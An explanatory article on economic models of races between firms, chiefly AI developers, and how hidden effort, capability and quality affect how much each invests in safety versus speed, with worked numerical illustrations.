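# Safety investment in quality races between firms that cannot see each other's effort or quality

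## What is a quality race, and what can its firms not see?

A quality race is a contest in which firms gain both by releasing a product early and by releasing a better one. These aims conflict because a firm that spends longer improving its product may lose the market to a faster rival. Safety is one part of quality, and firms are tempted to skimp on it because buyers often cannot judge it. Economists built the standard models of races between firms around 1980, with patents in mind. Much of the newest theory concerns companies developing artificial intelligence (AI).

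For example, two firms, A and B, might each have working software that drives delivery vans, with neither knowing that the other does. Three more months of testing would make either program safer by catching rare braking faults. If A tests and B releases at once, B signs up the large customers, and A's safer program arrives when most of the market is taken. If A releases at once, it may win those customers, but vans running its software will hit more people. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) describes the same trade-off for a drug company with a promising secret molecule. Each further test makes the drug safer and more likely to be approved, but gives a competitor more time to bring out a substitute.

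Capability means how well a product does the job buyers pay for, which here is how fast and cheaply the software gets parcels delivered. Safety effort is the time or money a firm spends on lowering the chance of harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that testing and research take money and delay the release, and that some precautions, such as capping a self-driving car's speed, make the product worse at its job. The delay hurts most when there is a first-mover advantage, meaning extra profit for whoever releases first. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be weak or absent, because latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from how its product is received. Firms have little reason to rush if releasing second is just as profitable.

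Preemption is a rival's release coming first and taking some or all of the reward. How likely it is depends on the rival's hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If A puts B's hazard rate of release at 0.1 a month, the chance that B releases during A's three months of testing is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. (It is a little under 30% because B can release only once.)

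An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each firm, in which no firm can do better by changing only its own, given what it knows. Economists use it to predict what self-interested firms will do, and the result may be an outcome none of them likes. For example, A and B might each do better by releasing early, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both test for three months.

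### The patent race

Go back a year, to when neither program worked. A and B were then in the situation that economists modelled first, a race to make a discovery. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has each firm put down a sum of money at the start. The money buys a random completion date, and more money makes an early date likelier. Firm i then has a constant hazard rate of success, h_i, and whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. Two formulas follow:

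- Firm i's chance of winning = h_i / (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)
- Expected wait until somebody wins = 1 / (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)

While both firms are still searching, A finishes in any short interval dt with probability h_A dt, and one of the two firms finishes with probability (h_A + h_B) dt. So when the first finish comes, the chance that it is A's is h_A / (h_A + h_B). The rates are constant, so this chance is the same however long the race lasts. An event with a constant hazard rate takes, on average, one divided by that rate to happen, so the average wait for the first finish is 1 / (h_A + h_B).

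Suppose A's rate is 0.3 a month and B's is 0.1. The race lasts 2.5 months on average, and A wins 75% of the time. If A moves a third of its engineers from building to testing and its rate drops to 0.2, the race lasts 3.3 months on average, and A wins 67% of the time.

Does more competition make each firm try harder? The answer turns out to hang on when the firm pays its bills. In Loury's model a firm pays everything up front, and A's expected profit is

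V × h_A / (h_A + h_B + r) − x_A

where V is the value of the prize, r is the rate at which A discounts later money and x_A is what A put down. More rivals make it less likely that any given dollar wins the prize, so each firm spends less. The discovery still comes sooner, because more firms are looking for it. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, let firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. Hammond (2022), in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, sets out the resulting cost: a firm's rate of spending divided by the sum of the hazard rates. At $2 million a month and the original rates, A expects to pay $2 million / 0.4, or $5 million.

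That one change reverses Loury's result, so each firm works harder as the number of rivals grows. A firm's gain from winning today is the prize minus the value of still being in the race tomorrow. That value is lower when there are more rivals, so each firm gains more by winning now.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms change their effort over time and gives imitators a smaller prize. More rivals again mean more effort from each firm when a patent shuts imitators out completely, but may mean less when imitation is profitable.

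In all three models, a firm that has been searching for five years is no closer to success than one that started this morning, because past work has no effect on the hazard rate. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can pull ahead. Reinganum assumes that firms know each other's costs, prizes and odds but keep their research findings secret. Past findings do not change anyone's odds from then on, so a firm that could see its rival's findings would behave just as before.

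When past work affects a firm's chance of success, it matters which firm is ahead and which firms know it. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues study a race in which experience raises the hazard rate and both firms lose money if both stay in to the end. If the follower has no way of overtaking, it drops out at once, however small the leader's head start. If each firm sees the other's research effort only after a delay, the follower can overtake before the leader reacts, so it may stay and compete. As the delay shrinks to zero, the follower again drops out early.

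In Doraszelski's (2003) *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's accumulated knowledge and current effort both add to its hazard rate. The firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader, which can rely more on the knowledge it has accumulated. Doraszelski's example is Celera Genomics, which entered the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog in 1998 and had a draft by 2000.

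### Quality and harm

In all of these models the race ends when somebody makes the discovery, but for A and B the difficulty starts there. The prize V is the same whether or not the winner's vans brake properly. When A moved its engineers to testing, the formula therefore counted the fall in its chance of winning from 75% to 67% but had no term for the safer product. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, by contrast, discoveries arrive by chance, and a firm chooses its maturation time, which is how long it keeps improving a working product before release. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development could also be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, with a new round after every release.

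The patent race model also leaves out harm to people outside the race. Buyers who could see exactly how safe each program was would pay more for the safer one. That would give A some reason to test, but not enough, because the pedestrians at risk are not buyers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered other drivers and pedestrians as well as the owners. Liability law and regulation exist partly to make manufacturers bear the cost of such harm, but Askell and colleagues doubt that either is yet strong enough to do so for AI.

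Some accidents also hurt the firm's rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a shared disaster, in which one firm's accident destroys every firm's profits. Two firms choose how fast to raise their capability, while a safety threshold (the state of safety research, for instance) rises at its own fixed pace. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate of disaster, which depends on how far the leader has gone past the threshold. Each firm then has a selfish but only partial reason for caution, since it ignores the losses of its rival and everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) accordingly treats the hazard that a firm imposes on others separately from its impatience and from the contest for the prize.

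### Four kinds of hidden information

"The firms cannot see each other" can mean several things, which need separate treatment because they require different models and can have opposite effects on safety.

| What is hidden | Who is in the dark | In the case of the vans |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's capability | Rivals, and regulators unless the firm must report it | A does not know whether B's software works yet |
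| A rival's safety effort | Rivals, and usually buyers and regulators | A does not know how many engineers B has put on testing |
| The date a rival will release, or stop developing | Rivals; buyers and regulators too, until an announcement | A does not know whether B will launch next week |
| The true quality of a product on sale | Buyers and regulators, and sometimes the firm itself | Customers do not know how often the brakes fail |

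A firm may hide its capability for a time by not releasing anything. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create danger.

A decision to stop is different because it is an act that a rival may notice late or never. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The news arrives at a hazard rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. A firm that stops must therefore expect its rival to carry on for a while without knowing.

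Quality is the only item in the table that can stay hidden after release. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers who cannot tell a safe product from a risky one will not pay extra for the safe one, which removes much of the commercial reason to make it. A firm may also be wrong about its own product's quality if it has not tested it enough.

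Hidden safety effort is the simplest of the four to model. Suppose A fixes its testing budget in January and B fixes its own in March, without having seen A's. B could not react to a budget it had not seen, and A, knowing this, could not influence B by choosing a different one. The two firms are in the same position as if they had chosen at the same time, so economists treat an unobserved choice as a simultaneous one. Each firm works out what the other would sensibly do and picks its best reply. If A knows B's costs and prizes, it can do this without seeing anything B does.

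Whether players can see each other's choices can affect how much effort they make. In *Optimal Sequential Contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) studies contests in which a player's chance of winning is proportional to its effort, as it is in a simple version of Loury's race with very patient firms. Total effort rises when later players can see the efforts of earlier ones. Five players who move in turn and see all earlier efforts put in more total effort than 24 who see nothing, because early players try harder to discourage later ones. The effect disappears with only two identical players. However, the result concerns effort to win. Testing slows a firm down, so seeing it may encourage a rival, and Hinnosaar's result does not settle what happens in that case.

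A hidden capability is harder to deal with, because A can deduce B's budget from B's incentives but not whether B's software works. A has to hold beliefs, meaning a probability for each capability B might have, and revise them as evidence comes in using Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. Its equilibrium has to specify what a firm would do at every level of capability it might have, and each firm's beliefs have to match what the other would actually do.

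Suppose A starts by thinking it equally likely that B does or does not have a working program. A also thinks that if B had one, there would be a 40% chance of its having released it within three months. Three months pass and B releases nothing. That silence had a probability of 0.6 if B has a program and 1 if it does not, so A's new estimate that B has one is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

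A can relax a little and keep testing. But the 40% was a guess about how B behaves. If B is a careful firm that would have tested for the full three months anyway, it was certain to stay silent either way, and A should still put the chance at 50%.

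## How does a firm divide its resources between speed and safety?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to be first with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays the AGI's arrival. Fudenberg and Koh note that each firm makes this choice once and for all.

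In the model, splitting an industry's resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Why more firms means more speed

A made-up race shows the logic. (Its formulas are an illustration and not those of the paper.) Each of n identical firms puts a share a of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. If it wins, its product causes a disaster with probability a, and otherwise it earns a prize worth 1. A firm that loses the race or causes a disaster gets nothing. If the other firms' speeds add up to S, firm A expects to earn

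a / (a + S) × (1 − a)

The first part is A's chance of winning and the second is its chance of surviving the win. A little more speed raises the first and lowers the second, and A should stop where the two percentage changes are equal:

(A's chance of losing) / a = 1 / (1 − a)

The left side is the percentage gain in A's chance of winning from a small increase in speed. It depends on A's chance of losing because A can only take wins that would otherwise have gone to its rivals. When all n firms choose the same share, each loses with probability (n − 1)/n, and the equilibrium is

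a = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

With two firms, each puts 1/3 of its effort into speed, so the winner causes a disaster 1/3 of the time. With five firms, both figures rise to 4/9. Each of the five starts with a 20% chance of winning, so it has more to gain from speed than a firm that already wins half the time. A firm with no rivals would put almost nothing into speed, since it would win anyway.

### Racing for a prize not worth having

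A firm may race even if it thinks the result might be a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can expect to gain from AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that above this size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

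The illustration needs two changes to show this. First, a disaster now makes every firm lose as much as the prize is worth, whichever firm causes it. Second, success takes time. A firm's hazard rate of success is R × a, where R is its resources, and firms discount later gains and losses at rate r. In the table, "scarce" means R = r and "ample" means R = 10r.

| Number of firms | Disaster risk, scarce resources | Disaster risk, ample resources | Value of the race to each firm, ample resources |
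|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | +0.15 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | −0.13 |

The critical size here is three firms. In general it is 2 + 1/D, where a disaster costs D times the prize, so a worse disaster lowers it. With five firms, each expects to lose 0.13 by racing, but a firm that quit while the other four carried on as before would expect to lose 0.26. All five would be better off if nobody raced, but no firm can bring that about alone.

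The table also shows why extra resources lower risk in one market and raise it in another. In the paper, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical size. As in Lee and Wilde's patent race, a firm in the illustration gains less from winning now when staying in the race is worth more. Extra resources end the race sooner, so firms discount its outcome less. With two firms, the outcome is good on average, so extra resources make staying in the race worth more and give each firm less reason to hurry. With five firms, the outcome is bad on average, so extra resources make staying in the race worth less and winning now more attractive. With three firms, the race is worth nothing either way, so resources make no difference to risk.

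A government that rations computing power to make AI safer could therefore make it less safe if there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources to invest in both safety and new capability.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe deters nobody. Its players choose when to deploy, and the catastrophe appears in everyone's payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. In the illustration, the cancellation is only partial. If A and B are equally careless, a disaster is as likely whoever wins, so fear of it gives A no reason to let B win. But A can still make its own product safer, and it has more reason to do so when a disaster would do more harm. With two firms and very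 ample resources, the share devoted to speed falls from 1/3 when a disaster only destroys the prize to 1/5 when every firm also loses an amount equal to the prize. The size of the catastrophe becomes completely irrelevant only if firms cannot affect how likely it is.

### What changes when effort is hidden

Go back to the simple race between A and B, in which each puts 1/3 into speed. They have the same capability and both know it, so the only thing either can hide is how it divides its effort. Now let A choose first, in public, and in a way it cannot reverse. B's best reply to a share a is

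b = √(a² + a) − a

If A chooses 1/3, B also chooses 1/3, but for each percentage point that A takes off its speed, B takes off only about a quarter of a point. This follows from the stopping rule above, because when A slows down, B is more likely to win anyway and has less to gain from speed, while the danger of spoiling its own victory is as great as before.

A can work this out before it chooses. Its best public choice is about 0.28, and B replies with about 0.32. The average risk of disaster falls from 33% to about 30%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise include commitment devices among the policies that can help. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, when a firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors slow down in response.

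If B cannot see A's choice, the gain disappears. Suppose A announces that it will choose 0.28. If B believed this and chose 0.32, A would do better by going back up to 0.33. B knows that, so it ignores the announcement, and both end up at 1/3 again. Even if A really did choose 0.28, B would still choose 1/3, and A would win less often.

A's caution would still reduce the risk if B could not see it. With A at 0.28 and B at 1/3, the risk is about 31%, so three quarters of the reduction comes from A's own restraint and a quarter from B's response. Visibility matters mostly because it gives A a selfish reason to hold back.

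That reason is weak. A's expected profit rises from 0.333 to 0.337 when it commits in public, while B's rises to 0.362. Each firm would rather the other went first. A might well decide that the gain of about 1% was not worth the trouble of letting outsiders inspect its budget, or the risk that they would learn something else while they were there. Proving that it had spent the money on safety would not be enough either, if A could move the engineers back next month. (Firms that watch each other for years have further ways to reward caution, which a single choice leaves out.)

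A government could supply the visible caution itself by entering the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry improves welfare in some environments. The benefit is not guaranteed, because a public project also adds a competitor. If a public firm joins the firms in the illustration and visibly puts a fixed 10% of its effort into speed, the private firms raise their own share from 33% to 36%, and average risk falls only slightly, from 33.3% to 32.8%. If the public firm puts in 20%, average risk instead rises to 34.0%.

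### How much of the pressure comes from the contest?

Firms may hurry because they are impatient, because they ignore the harm they do to others, or because they want to beat their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies each motive. It models three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab harms all three.

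The paper asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. It measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over time. With N labs the answer is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of what the whole industry has at stake, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

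| Source of the pressure | Term | Size, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25 |
| Ignoring harm to the other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| The contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083. If one rule set the same research share for all the labs to maximize their joint payoff, impatience would be their only reason to avoid delay, and they would accept a month's delay for a reduction one thirty-third as large. In the calibrated model, the racing labs put half their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and cause a catastrophe with probability 75%. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%.

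The 7.5 that makes the contest look like almost the whole problem is a remainder, not a measurement. The paper assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, calculates how much danger a month's delay would remove at that pace, and attributes to the contest whatever impatience and ignored harm cannot explain. The 75% is also an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

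The contest's share also depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from moving to the common rule. If labs first have to count all the harm their own research does, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that takes into account a third of the danger it creates will take three times the risk for the same prize.

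With a starting probability of 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%. Below about 12% the calibration breaks down, because impatience and ignored harm would by themselves make labs race faster than the paper assumes. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. It reasonably argues that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the general case those surveys cover, but the size of the contest's share remains very uncertain. A safer conclusion is that a lab with a prize to win and rivals to beat will accept more danger than the same lab without them.

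The same model gives less reason to expect rivals to match a lab's caution. When one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. A small slowdown may even make rivals speed up. In this model a lab that loses the contest keeps a business of some value, and with N labs, rivals match a small slowdown only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that value. Two labs always meet this condition. With three labs the prize must be more than three times as large, and with five more than fifteen times. A month's lead matters most when a lab's odds of winning are close to even. In a crowded field every lab's odds are low, so when one holds back, the others' odds move closer to even and they gain more from speed. The gain from visible caution in the two-firm illustration therefore may not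 carry over to an industry with many firms.

### When the least careful firm sets the risk

In all these models, a firm's caution makes its own product safer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the least careful player instead sets the risk for everybody. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, for example by limiting what an AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player goes past a threshold whose position nobody knows, all players suffer a catastrophe.

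Suppose player A is stricter than player B. B's choice determines the danger, so A's extra caution protects nobody and only makes A less likely to win. A does better by loosening its restrictions to match B's. In equilibrium, all players are equally lax, even if some care far more about safety than others. How lax they can stay depends only on the player who values winning most, since that player is the first to be tempted to loosen further.

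Polborn cites the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, as an example of someone with no such temptation. Compton wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking a bomb that set off the oceans. Yet he later agreed to proceed if the odds of disaster were below about three in a million.

Let π be the value of winning to the keenest player, compared with a catastrophe that costs 1. (This is a different π from the prize share above.) Let α measure how strongly the contest favours the player with the strongest technology. If danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium with N players is

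1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

Players can take large risks even when they care much more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning. Suppose there are two players, and the one keenest to win values winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe when α = 3, and 42% when α = 30, where a small technical lead nearly decides the contest.

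More players make this race safer. At α = 30, the probability falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five, whereas in the earlier illustration moving from two firms to five raised the risk from 33% to 44%. In both cases, being a little more reckless gives a firm a slightly better chance of winning, and this benefit shrinks as the number of firms grows. But in the illustration, a firm's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, so it has less to fear from its own risks when there are more firms. In Polborn's model, going past the threshold destroys the firm whether or not it would have won, so the threat is as large with five players as with two.

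The right model therefore depends on how the accident would happen. If only the first AGI is dangerous, merging firms should help. If each developer's system could separately cause a catastrophe and the most reckless developer determines the outcome, the number of firms matters less than how much restraint that developer shows. In practice, an extra firm might also be more reckless than all the others, a possibility that Polborn's result on the number of players leaves out because it holds the keenest player fixed.

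Hidden effort also does harm in this model, but for a different reason. It is always an equilibrium for every player to drop all restrictions, because a player who expects the others to do so gains nothing by keeping its own. Players who choose without seeing each other can get stuck there. If they move in turn and can see earlier moves, Polborn notes, only the safest equilibrium survives. Seeing those moves lets players who already prefer a safer outcome count on one another.

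### Do safety and speed really share one budget?

Most of these results assume that each dollar spent on safety leaves one dollar less for speed. This is partly true of AI labs, because capability research and safety research use the same chips. But labs also use chips to serve customers, and they could move some of those chips to safety research instead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers a third use of computing power, serving customers. If labs could use it only for safety and research, more safety would mean less research. But in the paper's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs increase research from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers, because safer systems make speed less dangerous to the lab itself. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but under a common limit on speed the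 same safety share would reduce it to 4%. The paper applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

A real lab could not drop its customers so easily, because it needs their revenue to pay for its next round of chips. The model leaves out this revenue, so a lab in it loses nothing by taking chips away from customers. The exercise shows that a rule on safety spending need not slow any lab down, but it probably overstates how much labs would speed up.

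The total budget also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. A lab whose budget quadruples can triple its safety spending and still have more than four times as much for everything else. Safety spending can therefore rise every year while its share of the budget falls. The share determines risk in the illustration, but if safety research produces knowledge that protects all later systems, the absolute amount matters too.

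Some precautions, like the speed cap on a self-driving car, use almost none of a firm's budget. In Polborn's main model, restrictions have no direct cost but make the technology weaker. A very rich firm in that position could still feel the full pressure to be reckless, so extra resources would not increase safety the way they do in a small market in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

Outsiders have trouble checking this because labs do not publish how they divide their effort. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* tries to estimate the division from the titles of research outputs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published. It uses a language model to judge whether each title is about safety and tracks the safety share over time. It warns against reading much into the differences between DeepMind and the other two, because a paper in an index is not the same as a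 blog post on a company's front page. Titles are also a poor guide to spending. A lab may publish its safety work to reassure the public and keep its capability work secret from rivals, which would make the published safety share much higher than the real one. A proper test of the one-budget assumption would need internal records of staff and computing time from before and after a strong new rival appeared.

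## Does hiding capability make firms more careful?

In most of the races above, the firms were equally capable and knew it. Real rivals differ in capability, and a firm that does not know how it compares must choose the same level of safety whether its rival is more or less capable. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked whether this ignorance makes a race safer. In their model, risk is lowest when no firm knows anyone's capability, including its own. If firms know their own capability, hiding it from rivals can raise or lower the risk.

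### Three states of knowledge

Each firm draws a capability c uniformly at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's product is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. So e measures how much a firm minds losing, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e depends largely on money. If the loser would keep a business worth half the prize, e = 1/2.

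The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a firm's score. At μ = 1, that is just enough to offset the largest possible gap in capability.

Suppose A and B know nothing about either firm's capability. They are in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If A lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it also wins when B is more capable by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ. Each extra win gives A s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. But A's product is now less safe by ε in the half of all races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/2, so

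s = μ / (2e)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both firms choose 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 1/2.

Now suppose each firm knows its own capability but only the odds on its rival's. A firm with capability x chooses safety s(x). More capable firms end up with higher scores, so this firm wins with probability x/μ. It could raise its score to that of a firm with capability x + dx. It would then beat any rival in between, which adds dx/μ to its chance of winning, and each such win would gain it e·s(x). To do this it must give up (1 − s′(x))dx of safety, which hurts it in the x/μ of cases that it would have won anyway. Balancing the two gives

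e·s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)), and therefore s(x) = x / (1 + e)

With e = 1, a firm's safety is half its capability. The more capable firm wins, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. The strongest possible firm is as careful as it was when it knew nothing, and every weaker firm is less careful. A weak firm rarely wins, so it loses little by making its wins more dangerous.

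Finally, suppose both firms know both capabilities, and A leads by Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can match A's score only by choosing s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to B, and letting A win is worth (1 − e)s. B is indifferent when

s = Δ / e

A can therefore choose that much safety, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. When e = 1, A's safety equals its lead. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so A's average safety is 1/3 and the risk is again 2/3.

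| What each firm knows | Winner's safety (maximum 1) | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/(2e) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Its own capability | x/(1 + e) | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 2/3 | 5/12 |

The paper's general formulas give the same six risks, which do not support the claim in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. At e = 1/2, letting firms see each other's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that this can happen when e and μ are low.

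The conditions in the safest row are hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to them, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. But a firm with a working product learns about its own capability through testing. Firm A, for example, can hardly test its van software for braking faults without learning how good the software is.

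### Why the risk is 2/3 in both cases

The equality at e = 1 is not a coincidence. A losing firm then gets nothing, so A's expected payoff is

(capability − score) × chance of winning

Each firm faces the same problem as a bidder in an auction. The firm's capability corresponds to the bidder's value for the item, its score to the bid, and its safety to the bidder's profit after paying.

When firms know only their own capability, the race works like a first-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays its own bid. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each should bid half its value. The winner's value averages 2/3, so on average it pays 1/3 and gains 1/3.

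When both capabilities are public, A needs only to match B's highest possible score, which is B's whole capability with no precautions. This works like a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the loser's value. B's capability averages 1/3, so on average A again uses 1/3 to win and keeps 1/3 for precautions. Auction theorists call this equality of averages revenue equivalence. It holds here for any number of firms as long as e = 1 and μ is at most 1.

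The comparison with an auction fails when e is below 1, because the loser of the race benefits from the winner's safety, whereas a losing bidder does not normally care how much profit the winner makes. Suppose e = 1/2 and B knows that its capability is 0.3 below A's. A can choose safety of 0.6, because B would rather have half the benefit of a fairly safe win by A than win itself with safety of 0.3. If B knew only that its own capability was low, it could not tell whether A was strong enough to be worth yielding to, so it would choose less safety in case A was not.

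The similarity also fails when μ is above 1, because a firm with a very large lead cannot be more than completely safe. At e = 1/2, seeing each other's capabilities makes two firms safer if μ is below about 1.67 and more dangerous if it is above. When capability matters a great deal, firms that know only their own capability take big risks only if they are weak, and a weak firm wins only if its rival is weak too. The probability that both are weak falls as 1/μ². Firms that can see each other's capabilities take big risks whenever those capabilities are close, at any level, and the probability of that falls only as 1/μ.

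The number of firms can matter for the same reason. If e = 1/2 and firms know only their own capability, going from two firms to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1. When μ = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because five firms are unlikely to all be weak.

Firms could lower e by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give away part of any extremely large profits. If firms value the donated money as much as their own, pledging half the prize lowers e from 1 to 1/2. In the table, that reduces the risk in every row, with the largest reduction when firms know nothing.

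### Adding luck

So far the higher score has always won, however small the lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, call this assumption extreme, because a better-equipped team can still pick the wrong approach. The published version of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describes states racing for a military technology, but its model suits firms just as well. Capability, safety and payoffs are as before. The change is that A now wins with probability

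p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × A's lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 8, a firm with a lead of 0.25 wins 88% of the time, and at m = 2 it wins 62% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's. Emery and colleagues suggest that m is high when everyone is scaling up a known method and low when nobody knows which method will work.

When capabilities are public, A stops cutting safety at the point where

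p = m × p(1 − p) × (A's safety − (1 − e) × B's safety)

The left side is what A loses by being slightly less safe in races it would win anyway. The right side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what a win is worth to A. Firms of equal capability have p = 1/2, so each chooses safety of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1/2 and m = 8, each chooses safety of 1/2. Without luck, equal firms would drop every precaution.

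| A's lead in capability | A's safety | B's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 11% |

Revealing capabilities therefore helps if it shows that one firm is far ahead, and does harm if it shows that the firms are level. When one firm is far ahead, the laggard largely gives up trying to win by cutting corners, and the leader can be more careful. But the laggard gives up only if it can tolerate losing. At e = 1, a firm that finds itself 0.5 behind lowers its safety from 0.25 to 0.16, and the race becomes safer only because the leader raises its own.

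Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the space race as an example of two close rivals. The United States gave its satellite programme little priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then rushed a launch that failed in December, and succeeded in January. The paper's examples of laggards that gave up are Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but stayed out of a race they had no hope of winning. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered countries civilian nuclear technology in return for staying out. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the paper picks one or two for each prediction.

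#### Does luck make openness safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that hiding capability does make firms more careful. In their simulation, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m is above 6. They therefore recommend openness about capabilities in races that are not very decisive.

This result appears to come from an error in the formula for private capabilities. If μ is almost zero, all firms have practically the same capability and nothing to hide, so private and public capabilities should lead to the same safety. But at e = 1, the condition for public capabilities gives 2/m, while the formula for private ones gives about 1.39/m. The discrepancy arises because the proof in the 2022 draft treats a rival's luck as part of its capability, so the rival adjusts its safety to luck it should not know about yet.

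The error makes private capabilities look more dangerous than they are. At m = 5, the published formula gives a risk of about 40% for private capabilities, slightly above the 39% for public ones. Solving the race numerically from the payoffs gives about 30%, so hiding capability lowers the risk at that value.

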